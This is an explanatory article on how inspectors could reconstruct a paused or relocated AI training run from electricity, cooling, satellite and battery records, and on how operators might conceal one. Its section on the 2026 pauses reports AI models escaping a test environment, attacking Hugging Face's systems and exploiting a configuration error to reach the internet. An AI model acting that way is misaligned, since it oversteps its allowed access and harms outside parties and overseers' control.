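# Forensic traces a paused or relocated AI training run leaves in a data center

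## What would an inspector have to prove after a run has stopped or moved?

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The largest runs use tens of thousands of accelerators (chips for AI computation, such as data-center GPUs) for weeks or months. Governments that wanted to limit advanced AI could agree to restrict these runs, because they need so much equipment and electricity that outsiders might be able to measure it. Such limits are usually stated in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. An agreement might ban any run above a certain number of FLOP and allow inspectors to check data centers for compliance.

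Before inspectors arrive, the data center's operator can pause a run for a few days or move it to another building. The run still leaves records in the electrical and cooling equipment, the software that assigned the work to machines, the network and the storage, and possibly physical changes or counts in the chips. How much an inspector can conclude from these traces depends on how a run works and on what exactly the agreement forbids.

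### How a large run works

A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model predicts its training data well. In synchronous training, the usual method for large runs, all the accelerators go through the same cycle together, called an iteration. Each group of accelerators receives its own portion of the data and computes the model's predictions. It then works backward from the errors to compute a gradient, which lists the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce those errors. The groups exchange and average their gradients over the network. A procedure called the optimizer uses the averaged gradient to update the parameters, and the next iteration starts from the new values. An iteration typically takes seconds to tens of seconds, and a long run repeats it many thousands of times.

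No accelerator can start the next iteration until the exchange is complete, so tens of thousands of chips compute and wait in step, and one broken chip can hold up all the others. To limit lost work, operators save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and the optimizer's working numbers. After a failure or a deliberate stop, the run resumes from the latest checkpoint and loses only the work done since.

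This makes a run easy to pause. A pause leaves the accelerators, cabling, storage and software in place, along with any logs that were retained. It also adds a trace, because power draw, network traffic and checkpoint writing all fall and later rise together.

Moving a run removes more evidence than stopping it. The operator needs to bring only the latest checkpoint, the training data and the code to the new site. The old accelerators can stay behind and run other jobs, which eventually overwrite some of the traces the run left. The records at the new site begin with a partly trained model. An inspector who visits only one of the sites finds evidence of a shorter run than the one that took place.

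### An example run

A hypothetical run shows the scale of these quantities. It uses accelerators comparable to the H100, a data-center GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022, with a peak of 989 teraFLOP (989 trillion operations) per second. Utilization is the share of that peak used for useful training arithmetic. The overhead factor is the power the whole facility draws divided by the power its computing equipment draws. Cooling and electrical losses account for most of the difference between the two.

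| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 50,000 | assumption |
| Useful computing rate | 2.0×10^19 FLOP per second | 50,000 × 989 teraFLOP/s × 40% utilization |
| Computing time | 90 days | assumption |
| Total computing | about 1.5×10^26 FLOP | rate × 7.8 million seconds |
| Agreed limit | 10^26 FLOP | assumption; the run passes it on day 59 |
| Facility power | 84 MW | 50,000 × 1.4 kW × overhead factor 1.2 |
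| Energy | 181 GWh | 84 MW × 2,160 hours |
| Model | 1 trillion parameters | assumption |
| Checkpoint | 14 TB every 30 minutes | 14 bytes per parameter |

For comparison, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training compute of that year's most powerful systems at roughly 10^25 FLOP. Newer chips do more work, so the same run needs fewer of them. With two and a half times the H100's peak performance and the same utilization, 20,000 chips would be enough. An inspector can therefore learn little from a count of accelerators without knowing which model they are.

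In variant A, the run pauses for five days and then continues at the same site, so 90 days of computing take 95 calendar days. In variant B, it moves to a second, equal site after 45 days. Each site then uses about 91 GWh and performs about 7.7×10^25 FLOP, which is below the limit of 10^26. An inspector with perfect records from one site would correctly conclude that the site had stayed within the limit, but would miss the violation without evidence linking the two halves.

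### Four things to prove

Suppose the agreement forbids any single training run above 10^26 FLOP from a given date. To show that the operator broke it, an inspector has to establish that:

- the accelerators were busy;
- the work they did was training;
- the training was one run, and that run exceeded the limit;
- it fell in the prohibited period.

An operator with something to hide has two obvious defenses. One is the idle claim, the false statement that the accelerators stood mostly unused. The other is the inference claim, the false statement that they were busy serving existing models. (Inference is the use of a finished model, for example to answer customers' questions.)

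A claim that the chips were idle is easier to refute than a claim that they only ran inference. Unused accelerators draw much less power than working ones, so a reliable electricity record of 181 GWh would be strong evidence against the idle claim, even if the inspector knew nothing about the content of the work. But the record would not refute the inference claim, because a cluster that serves millions of users also draws a lot of power. The hardware would not settle the question either. The *Summary* of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, notes that most chips that run AI models can also train them, so other states would need a way to check a state's claim that it only does inference.

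To rule out inference, the inspector needs a way to distinguish training from serving, and communication between chips may provide one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes restricting that communication in advance by giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to one another but an outside connection with only enough bandwidth for a finished model's text input and output, too little for gradients. An inspector who arrives after the run cannot apply this restriction retroactively. She can only check old network records, if any exist, for traffic that serving would not have needed.

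Proving that training took place does not prove a violation. The operator could claim to have done ten separate runs on 5,000 accelerators each, which would use the same electricity over the same 90 days but come to only 1.5×10^25 FLOP per run. The operator could also claim that the software reached less than 26% of the chips' peak instead of 40%, which would keep even a single run on all the accelerators for the full 90 days below the limit. Either claim might be true of some real data center, so a dishonest operator could plausibly make it.

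The date the prohibition takes effect also matters. If it took effect on day 46 of the example run, only half of the computing happened under it, and that half is below 10^26 FLOP. Whether the operator broke the agreement then depends on whether the text counts a run's whole total or only the operations after the starting date. A drafter can settle this in one sentence, but without it an inspector could reconstruct the run perfectly and still be unable to establish a violation.

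The operator can also combine defenses. The example run exceeds the limit by about half, so the operator can admit to 65% of the computing and explain away the remaining 35% as some mixture of idle time, customer traffic and small experiments. As a rough standard, an inspector could catch the example run with an estimate of training compute that has an error of 10%, but not with one that has an error of 50%.

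Strong evidence for the later items on the list often does not prove the earlier ones. For example, a checkpoint found on a forgotten disk is excellent evidence that somebody trained a large model, and its contents may help estimate how much computing went into it. But it does not show that the accelerators in this building did the work, or in which months. The inspector therefore needs traces that cover different items and can be linked by time, place and quantity.

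### Who holds the traces

The operator holds most of the traces. Job records, cooling logs, network statistics and the storage system are all on its premises and under its administrators' control. They are also the most detailed evidence, since the operator collects them to keep the machines working. Wasil and colleagues identify doctoring logs as a way to evade data-center inspections.

Outside parties hold less detailed records, but the operator cannot simply delete them. The electric utility meters the site for billing. A telecommunications carrier may keep figures on the traffic between two sites. Suppliers of chips, servers and software have delivery papers, repair histories and sometimes telemetry (measurements that equipment sends about its own operation). How independent these records are depends on who the operator is. Scher and Thiergart assume that the likely cheater is a well-resourced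 state, and a state may be able to instruct its utilities and carriers as easily as its data centers. In that case, a foreign supplier's records would be better evidence than a domestic utility's.

The hardware is a different kind of evidence because, although it sits in the operator's building, it may contain counts or signs of wear that the operator has no ordinary means of changing. How much of this evidence exists in current accelerators depends on their particular components.

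An inspector who monitors a run live picks the sensor, sets how often it measures and keeps the data. After the run has stopped or moved, she has to rely on what the operator's equipment recorded for billing or maintenance, at intervals chosen for those purposes. Those records last only for the retention period, the time before they expire or new data overwrites them. A meter that reports every 15 minutes can show that 84 MW flowed, but not training iterations that last ten seconds.

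### What the verification proposals expect

Most research since 2024 on how states could verify AI agreements concerns sites that the parties have prepared in advance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, considers computing on thousands of chips for several months. The example run easily fits that description. The paper divides verification into checking that declared uses of computing comply with the rules and checking that no undeclared uses exist, whether in known data centers or hidden ones. A run that stopped before the visit is mostly a case of undeclared use in a known data center.

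Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, which could log traces of the chips' activity; devices that tap the network between chips; analog sensors, such as power meters; whistleblower programs; interviews with staff; and national intelligence. Network taps and dedicated sensors record nothing from before they are installed. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could circumvent the chip and device layers until research has advanced substantially, whereas the layers that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation. These layers can also cover a run that has already stopped or moved, because an engineer who worked on it will still remember it three months later, though she may not be willing to talk about it.

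Wasil and colleagues come closest to describing the visit itself. Their inspectors would compare chip identifiers with the declared inventory, read chip activity logs, examine records of training runs and look for tampering with the hardware. They also suggest challenge inspections at short notice, modeled on those of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which would give the operator less time to prepare. They think energy measurements could yield an approximate FLOP count, though perhaps one accurate enough to detect only large violations. For inspections to reveal unauthorized training, they add, the agreement would probably have to require chips that keep some form of activity log, a condition that weakens the whole scheme for existing sites.

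Scher and Thiergart put more of the burden on the operator. Under their approach, known as compute accounting, the operator would keep a registry of what the chips did and show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Inspectors could test the registry by rerunning some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would distinguish training from other work when a capable state is trying to deceive, but they think temporary access to the code would help by supplying correctly labeled examples from the same machines. They also warn that a prohibition would push large runs into many smaller sites, perhaps with 5,000 chips each, which is a much more extreme form of variant B.

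*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that developers can split training across distant sites with little loss of efficiency. On that assumption, it concludes that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-center computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Verification would require new hardware in the data centers and a shared facility for confidential checks, so the conclusion has little bearing on a run that took place before these existed.

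Two proposals from November 2026 rely more on company records than on hardware. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any scheme for slowing AI development requires auditors to verify both that the computing they can see matches the company's account and that the company has no computing they cannot see. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a database that lists every workload with its chip type, time window and accelerator-hours. Research jobs would also list an owner and pointers to code and data, and the company would estimate idle capacity separately. An inspector with this database would have the company's idle and inference claims in writing, month by month, before any dispute began. Dean and Larsen do not consider the basic version robust against a company that wants to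 cheat. They think additional measures could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing, a company with more than about 830,000 comparable accelerators could fit the whole example run inside the error.

### The pauses of 2026

No such agreement was in force when developers began to announce pauses, but the announcements raised a similar problem of proof. OpenAI announced a pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, after a July incident in which its models escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The two-week pause was partial. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the largest planned runs were still on hold at the time of the announcement, while smaller training and evaluations continued. Two weeks later, Nolan (2026)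 reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It restarted on October 1, eleven days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced the restart three weeks later, on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards, found new weaknesses and said that they had not verified the repairs. These accounts rely on the company's statements for the dates and extent of the pause.

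By the end of November, both companies were citing their own restraint in public arguments. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. InfoCom's Greek article *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, and that Anthropic had decided to delay the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. A competitor asked to match such a delay would reasonably want to know that it had happened.

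Checking a pause changes which of the four things to prove matter most. The size of the run matters less, because eleven days of secret work on the example cluster would break the promise even though it would come to only about 1.9×10^25 FLOP, under a fifth of the limit. The dates matter more, and because the August pause was partial, evidence of some training during that time would not contradict the claim of a pause. The type of training complicates the check further, because OpenAI's statements about both pauses concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Making the attempts is inference, and Dean and Larsen classify it that way. A developer that continued reinforcement learning during a pause could truthfully say that many of its accelerators were only running an existing model.

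## What do electricity and cooling records show about a past run?

Nearly all the electricity a data center draws becomes heat, so a training run shows up in the readings of both the power meters and the sensors that measure outgoing heat. An inspector can use either set of readings to estimate how much computing the machines could have done.

### Records from the grid connection to the rack

Power reaches an accelerator in stages. The utility's line ends at a substation, where the utility meters the site for billing and the grid operator monitors its load. Inside the site, batteries cover short interruptions and generators cover longer ones. Distribution equipment in each room splits the supply among racks, the cabinets that hold the servers.

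Most of these stages have some kind of meter, but no common rule sets how often each meter records or how long its owner keeps the data. The entries below are assumptions about an ordinary large site. An inspector would replace them with information from the site's tariff, permits and equipment manuals.

| Record | Interval | Holder | Retention period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility billing meter | 15 to 60 minutes | utility | years, because customers can dispute bills |
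| Grid-operator telemetry | a few seconds | grid operator | months in full detail, then averages |
| Generator controllers | seconds to minutes | operator | months; running-hour counts last as long as the engine |
| Fuel deliveries | each delivery or month | fuel supplier and operator | years, as part of the accounts |
| Battery controllers | events and running totals | operator, sometimes the manufacturer | events until the log fills; totals for the battery's life |
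| Room and rack meters | seconds to minutes | operator | weeks or months in full detail, then averages |

For the example run, a 15-minute billing meter would store 8,640 readings of about 21 MWh each. The readings should be accurate, since the utility's income depends on them. The bigger problem is that the meter may also cover other loads. If the cluster shares a grid connection with 400 MW of other computing, the run makes up only 17% of the metered load, and ordinary changes in the other load could hide much of the run. The inspector then needs readings from the meters on the individual halls, which belong to the operator.

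Billing meters also don't record power that the site generates itself. In August 2026, thermal footage from a drone showed at least 45 of 62 gas generators running at DataOne, a partly finished AI data center in New Jersey, according to Engadget's *Microsoft-backed AI data center has been accused of violating federal law*. The state's environmental agency said it had issued no permits for generators there and had no applications under review. An inspector who relied on utility bills and permit files would have missed this power.

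Fuel purchases are harder to overlook. Gas engines that are 40% efficient would burn about 43 million cubic meters of natural gas to power the whole example run, and the gas supplier would have meter readings and invoices. Diesel generators would need about 45 million liters, or 1,500 tanker loads of 30,000 liters each.

Batteries barely affect the total, because they return slightly less energy than they take in and could not power the site for long. The example cluster uses 2,000 MWh a day. Batteries can, however, smooth out short swings in load before they reach the utility's meter, so the load measured there is steadier than the load at the racks.

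The power records taken closest to the processors come from the servers. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) describes WattAMeter, an open-source program that logs each processor's power and can store the machine's identity and job number with it. The team used it to take ten readings a second at a US national laboratory. A commercial operator may have similar data for its own engineering, though probably not at that rate for months.

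Baker and colleagues explain that the accuracy of an energy estimate depends on where the power is measured. A few standard meters can cover a whole data center, but the inspector then has to estimate and subtract the energy used by cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment, and each subtraction adds error. Metering every accelerator separately would avoid this, but it might require changes to the server's design. For a past run, the inspector is limited to the measuring points the building's designer chose.

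### From energy to computation

The calculation is a single division:

computation = energy used by the computers ÷ energy per FLOP

In the example run, the facility used 181 GWh. Dividing by the overhead factor of 1.2 leaves 151 GWh for the computers, or 5.4×10^14 joules. Each accelerator accounts for 1,400 watts and does 396 trillion useful operations a second (40% of its peak), so each operation (FLOP) uses about 3.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Dividing the computers' energy by the energy per FLOP gives 1.5×10^26 FLOP, which matches the example run's total because the example was built from the same assumptions. A real inspector would have the 181 GWh but would need to get the overhead factor and the energy per FLOP from other sources.

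Suppose the operator makes the idle claim. Vercellino and colleagues measured a server with four H100s and found that it drew about 420 watts when idle, 12% of its rated 3,520 watts. Applied to the example's 84 MW, that share gives 10 MW for an idle site, or 22 GWh over 90 days. About 160 GWh remains unexplained. The computers' part of this excess is 133 GWh, which at 3.5 picojoules per FLOP allows about 1.4×10^26 FLOP. (This is slightly low, because the 3.5 picojoules include idle power that the subtraction has already removed. Correcting for it brings the answer back to 1.5×10^26.)

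The claim that the servers were idle fails regardless of the energy used per FLOP, because an idle server could not plausibly draw eight times its normal idle power. The amount of computing is much less certain. The next table varies the two assumptions while keeping the excess energy at 160 GWh and the power per accelerator at 1,400 watts.

| Utilization | Overhead factor | Computing the excess allows |
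|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.4×10^26 FLOP |
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.0×10^26 FLOP |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.7×10^26 FLOP |
| 40% | 1.1 | 1.5×10^26 FLOP |
| 40% | 1.3 | 1.3×10^26 FLOP |
| 30% | 1.3 | 0.9×10^26 FLOP |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.8×10^26 FLOP |

The plausible range runs from just below the limit of 10^26 to almost twice that, and most of the spread comes from utilization. Baker and colleagues put utilization across all kinds of AI work anywhere from below 1% to around 90%. They note that around 50% is already common in training, so an operator who claims 26% would at least have to explain why it was so low.

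The inspector and the operator may also disagree about which operations count. During training, chips often repeat calculations because storing the earlier results would take too much memory, and the repeats use electricity too. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, the chips execute 1.5×10^25 FLOP for a run declared as 10^25. If an inspector inferred from the energy that the chips had executed 1.5×10^26 operations, the operator could answer that a third of them were repeats. That would leave about 10^26, and a finding would depend on whether the agreement's limit includes repeated operations.

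Energy records can show conclusively that a site stayed under the limit if it used too little energy to reach it. Under the example's assumptions, an H100 running at its peak rate would use about 1.4 picojoules per FLOP. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes 39 GWh for the computers and 47 GWh for the whole facility, so a site with these chips that used 30 GWh could not have exceeded the limit in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Training in 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast, would roughly halve the energy needed. The two sites in variant B used about 91 GWh each, so this test would not clear either of them, even though each performed less than 10^26 FLOP.

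If an operator claims that its servers were running inference at full load, total electricity use cannot refute the claim, because training draws nearly the same power. In Vercellino and colleagues' tests, a four-GPU server running a language model leveled off at 2.8 to 2.9 kilowatts as requests increased. Sixteen such servers training an image model drew up to about 48 kilowatts, or 3 kilowatts each.

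#### Hiding training behind declared work

A more careful operator would declare some real inference and hide training behind it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much computing could be hidden this way from a perfect meter. They express it as β, the largest hidden computation that the energy total cannot exclude, divided by what the machine could do in the same time at its peak rate for the declared work. Two things limit it, and the smaller one applies:

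- energy: [h × (r_high − r_low) + s] ÷ r_hidden
- machine time: (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up. A declared operation can use anywhere from r_low to r_high in energy, depending on details the meter does not record, so an operator who runs it at the low end but lets the inspector assume the high end has spare energy for hidden work. The term s is similar slack from uncertainty about idle power, divided by the machine's peak rate. Dividing by r_hidden, the least energy a hidden operation can use, converts the spare energy into operations. In the limit on machine time, γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared one. More declared work creates more spare energy but leaves less machine time to use it, so the operator can hide the most work at an intermediate value of h.

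Kimpson and colleagues measured these costs on single A100s, the generation of Nvidia chips before the H100. A 16-bit operation cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, mainly depending on which numbers the chip multiplied. (Multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors.) The cheapest hidden operation, in 8-bit integers, cost 0.51 picojoules and could run twice as fast. With idle slack of 0.13 picojoules, the worst case comes when declared work fills 42% of capacity:

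(0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 1.16

The meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared-format capacity. This bound is pessimistic because real schedules may never reach all the extremes at once, so the team also built an actual pair of runs that used equal energy, one honest and one cheating. The cheating run hid work equal to 41% of capacity. If the hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, as serious training probably would, the bound falls from 116% to 66%.

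The example cluster could do 3.8×10^26 FLOP in 90 days at its peak rate, so hiding 10^26 FLOP would take 26% of its capacity. The A100 figures are only a rough guide to a building full of H100s, and Kimpson and colleagues offer no version for whole facilities. Still, both 66% and the demonstrated 41% are well above 26%.

The bound drops to 34% if the inspector reruns the declared work on her own chips and measures the energy it uses. Assuming that the hidden work resembles a real language model brings it to about 7%, and ruling out the idle power of a cold chip brings it to about 6%. These checks are hard to do after a run has ended. Rerunning the work helps only if the inspector knows its original clock speed, since clock speed and voltage change the energy per operation. Otherwise the bound stays near 100%. All these figures also assume that the declared work took place, which an operator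 falsely claiming to have run inference would still have to prove.

Baker and colleagues suggest a rule for getting around the utilization problem. The inspector counts the hours in which chips were active and assumes the declared work ran at a high utilization, so an operator cannot explain extra hours by claiming that its software was slow. The example run used 108 million chip-hours. An operator who declared 10^26 FLOP would get credit for 70 million of those hours at 40% utilization and would have to explain the other 38 million. An honest operator with slow software could fail this test. Baker and colleagues propose giving such operators technical help to reach the assumed rate, but that help would come too late for a run that is already over. Announcing the rule in advance would be fairer than applying it to old records.

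### The shape of the load

Even a meter that takes a reading every 15 minutes records when the load rose and fell. A single synchronous run on the whole cluster should draw close to 84 MW day and night, including weekends. A site that serves customers should show a daily cycle, because most customers sleep at night.

Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year at a 1 MW inference site, using published patterns of customer requests. Power rose after 9 in the morning, fell after 10 at night and was lower on weekends. This daily cycle faded as average use of the servers increased. At 80% average use, the servers were often full and peak power was only 1.2 times the average. A simulated site running many small training jobs had almost the same ratio at that level of use. A pronounced daily cycle is therefore evidence against one continuous run on the whole cluster, but steady power is compatible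 with training, busy inference or a queue of unrelated jobs.

Training sites can have a slight daily cycle too. Cooling equipment works harder on a warm afternoon, so the facility's total power draw rises even if the computers' draw stays constant. Rack meters would distinguish this cooling effect from customer demand, which a utility meter alone would not. The computing itself may also vary. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

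When the run in variant A pauses for five days, the site's power falls from 84 MW to about 10 MW. A 15-minute meter records 480 consecutive low readings, and the site uses about 8.9 GWh less than it would have at 84 MW. A sudden fall across the whole cluster is better explained by one job than by many, since independent jobs would normally finish at different times.

But data centers lose load for other reasons. Vercellino and colleagues mention a 2024 incident in Virginia in which 1.5 GW of data-center load disappeared within 82 seconds after a fault on a power line. The grid operator's records should show such a fault and how soon the load returned. Maintenance, a failed cooling pump or a departing customer would leave no such record outside the site. Downtime may also be common. *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, a 2026 Bloomberg report by Malik,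 quotes an unnamed person involved in financing data centers as saying that some were running only about 80% of the time. Over 90 days, that would mean 18 days of interruptions.

The restart is about as ambiguous. In Vercellino and colleagues' tests on up to 16 servers, a fine-tuning job took around three minutes to load its data and saved model before full computing began. A billing meter would record a ramp that short in only one or two readings, so it would look like a sudden rise in power. A site coming back from maintenance could produce the same rise, while a newly built hall would more likely start up in stages because technicians test one section at a time.

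In variant B, a 74 MW drop at the old site and a similar rise at the new one within a few days would suggest that a run had moved more strongly than either change alone. This pattern would justify further checks but wouldn't prove a move, because a company might also shift customer traffic to a site with cheaper electricity.

A pause sometimes leaves no step in the power record. Other jobs can take over accelerators as soon as training releases them, especially in a partial pause like the one OpenAI announced in August 2026. Malik also reports that some operators run dummy calculations, unrelated to training, to keep power steady and protect their equipment. These flatten the load for an ordinary reason, but an inspector could mistake the energy they use for training.

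More frequent power readings could reveal the training iterations themselves, but in simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), this required at least two meter readings a second.

### Cooling as a second measurement

Water or another liquid carries heat away from most large AI clusters. The heat it removes follows from three quantities:

heat per second = flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

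Warming a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4.19 kilojoules, so water that enters the computer halls at 30 °C and leaves at 40 °C carries off about 42 kilojoules per kilogram. Removing the 70 MW of heat that the example's computers produce therefore takes about 1,700 kilograms of water a second, or about 1.7 cubic meters. Over 90 days, the heat adds up to 151 GWh, the same amount of energy that the computers drew.

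Comparing heat with electricity also fills gaps in the power records. If the utility delivered 84 MW while the cooling loop removed 70 MW from the computers, the inspector can calculate the overhead factor as 1.2 instead of assuming it. If the utility delivered only 44 MW for the same 70 MW of heat, the remaining power must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from generators. Baker and colleagues propose checking measured power against the cooling system because hidden cables and unmetered backup generators could bypass the electricity meters.

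The temperature sensors limit the accuracy of the heat estimate. An error of half a degree in a 10 °C rise puts the estimate off by 5%. If the system uses twice the flow and a 5 °C rise, the same error becomes 10%. Many systems contain antifreeze, which lowers the liquid's heat capacity, so treating the mixture as pure water would overstate the heat. Changes in heat output also take time to appear in the cooling records. A loop holding 1,000 tonnes of water takes about ten minutes to circulate at the example's flow, and a large tank of chilled water can postpone the cooling load by hours. These delays hardly matter over a 90-day run, but they would make it harder to tell exactly when a pause happened.

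The building-control system, the software that runs the pumps, valves and chillers, usually records flow and temperature readings. It probably stores a value every one to fifteen minutes and keeps the archive for months or a few years, depending on disk space and settings. The operator controls this archive, but it contains many quantities that have to agree with one another. A falsely low heat reading would be hard to reconcile with fast pumps, open valves and high chiller power draw on a cool day.

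#### Water bills

Some sites get rid of heat by evaporating water in cooling towers. Evaporation removes about 2.4 megajoules per kilogram of water, so removing 70 MW of heat would evaporate 29 kilograms a second, or about 220,000 cubic meters over the run. The site would buy more than that, because operators regularly drain some water to prevent minerals from building up. A municipal water company would have billing records for these purchases.

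Monthly water bills are a coarse check on energy use. The five-day pause in variant A would lower the month's total by perhaps 15%, about as much as a change in the weather might. The relation between water and energy use also differs from site to site. Lei and Masanet (2022), cited in *Estimating data center water use* (2026), estimated this relation for US data centers by climate and cooling technology. A site that cools its water with fans alone may evaporate almost none of it, so a small bill does not support a claim that the site was idle until the inspector has looked at the cooling equipment.

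### Archived thermal images

Waste heat is visible from outside, so a satellite can record it during a run without the operator's help. SatVu, which sells thermal images, says one of its pictures of a US data center shows which sections were active and which were dormant, based on the heat of rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards. Commercial analysts also use drones this way. SynMax reports finding a 52 MW unit in operation at a Texas data center on January 21, 2026, when an industry database still listed it as under construction and due to start on February 28. Both companies are advertising their services, but the Texas case is close to what an inspector needs, which is a dated observation that contradicts a written record.

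A thermal image of a past run exists only if a working satellite imaged the site at the time. UP42, which sells satellite data, says on its product page *SatVu* that SatVu's catalog has a resolution of 3.5 meters and starts in 2026. The camera on the company's earlier satellite, HotSat-1, had failed, and Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* describes a period with no replacement in orbit. During that gap, SatVu released an older image of a cryptocurrency mine in Texas. A mine and an AI cluster can both give off a lot of heat, so the inspector needs other evidence of what the building contains.

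Public satellites have longer archives but less detail. HAQAST (2025), a NASA-supported team working on health and air quality, used the thermal sensor on Landsat 8 to study heat from data centers. Landsat 8 passes over each place every 16 days and measures heat in squares about 100 meters wide. Even with clear skies, it would have only about a 31% chance of measuring a site during a five-day pause.

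Several thermal images can still weaken a claim that the site was idle. If it had been idle half the time, the chance that ten images taken at unrelated moments would all show it hot is about one in a thousand. Ten hot images would therefore be evidence that the site was usually active, but they would not measure its energy use, because wind, sunlight and roof materials all affect the apparent temperature.

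Heat released into a river or the sea is even harder to measure. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) cites a case in which satellites tracked warm water up to 100 kilometers from a 5,900 MW nuclear plant in South Korea. That plant's electrical output alone is 84 times the example's computer load. SatVu's newer satellite records finer detail, but it lacks the pair of infrared channels that scientists use to correct sea temperatures for moisture in the air. Satellites with both channels produce much coarser images.

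Ordinary satellite photographs can help check dates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares visible features with announced milestones at xAI's Colossus in Memphis and a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Such images could show that a hall was unfinished when a run supposedly began there. They are less useful for showing what happened after construction ended.

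### Worn batteries, generators and turbines

Synchronous training causes power swings that strain the equipment supplying the accelerators. Malik interviewed more than three dozen power experts, and almost all of them said the physical stress was evident. Several described broken cranks on small gas engines. One unnamed person said turbines at Colossus had cracked, and the head of GeoPura, a British energy company, reported cracked turbines at much smaller data centers in the UK. Batteries installed to absorb the swings have sometimes needed replacement within months or even weeks. Some of the people quoted sell equipment that would solve the problem, so they have a reason to emphasize it, but the range of sources makes it unlikely that they invented it.

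At the scale of the example run, this mechanism could plausibly lead to early battery replacement. With ten-second iterations, the cluster completes about 780,000 iterations in 90 days. If a 20 MWh battery supplies an extra 30 MW for five seconds in each iteration, it delivers about 42 kWh each time and 32 GWh in total. That is equivalent to emptying the battery 1,600 times, or 18 times a day. Many batteries last for only a few thousand full cycles, but shallow cycles usually do less damage than deep ones, so this comparison does not predict the battery's life.

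Inferring training from a worn part would be much harder. Turbines also crack because of manufacturing faults, poor maintenance or frequent starts, and a crack can seldom be dated reliably. A site with good smoothing equipment could train for months without unusual wear, so undamaged turbines would not rule out training. To interpret any damage, an inspector would need failure rates for the same equipment at comparable sites that only ran inference.

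Battery records are probably more useful evidence than the damage itself. A battery used only for backup should have delivered little energy over its life, while one used to trade electricity might go through one or two full cycles a day. A total equivalent to 18 full cycles a day would suggest that the battery was constantly smoothing a fluctuating load. Training would be a likely cause, although other work with rapid power swings could produce the same total. If the controller saved dated totals, or the manufacturer collected them for warranty purposes, the inspector could check how much the total rose during the period of high power use. Invoices for replacement batteries and turbine repairs could also narrow down the dates.

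## Can stored measurements tell training from inference?

An operator that claims it was only running inference can admit to all the electricity it used, because serving customers at full load takes nearly as much power as training. To refute the claim, an inspector needs evidence of what the accelerators were doing. Several teams have shown that changes in power draw from second to second, or faster, can provide it. But they all used detailed recordings made for the purpose, and an inspector who arrives after the run can use only the readings that somebody happened to keep.

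### Why power follows the training cycle

Computing takes more power than exchanging gradients, so in synchronous training the whole cluster's power drops during each exchange and rises again when the next iteration starts. Kimpson and colleagues simulate this cycle using published figures, in which computing fills 55% to 80% of an iteration and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. The example cluster's computers draw 70 MW, so their power would fall by about 21 MW in every iteration for 90 days.

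Serving customers has no such common cycle. A server generates many replies at once, one small piece of text at a time, and its workload changes from step to step as new requests join the batch and others finish. Servers also work independently, so a rise at one often coincides with a fall at another. If 10,000 servers fluctuate independently, their combined fluctuation is only about 100 times that of a single server, compared with 10,000 times if they fluctuated in step.

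Measurements on real chips broadly agree. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded the power draw of individual Nvidia GPUs every tenth of a second during 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and 405 runs of serving. Fine-tuning produced short power cycles within longer ones, because each iteration processed several small batches before updating the model. Power also fell to a low plateau whenever the software stopped to save a checkpoint. Serving alternated between reading prompts, which takes more power, and generating replies, which takes less.

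But serving can also draw power in a regular pattern. When Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress, the requests started together and finished at about the same time, and then the next group started, so the pattern repeated. A public chatbot would rarely get such orderly traffic, but a company running a model over millions of stored documents might produce this pattern all day.

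### Finding the cycle with one meter

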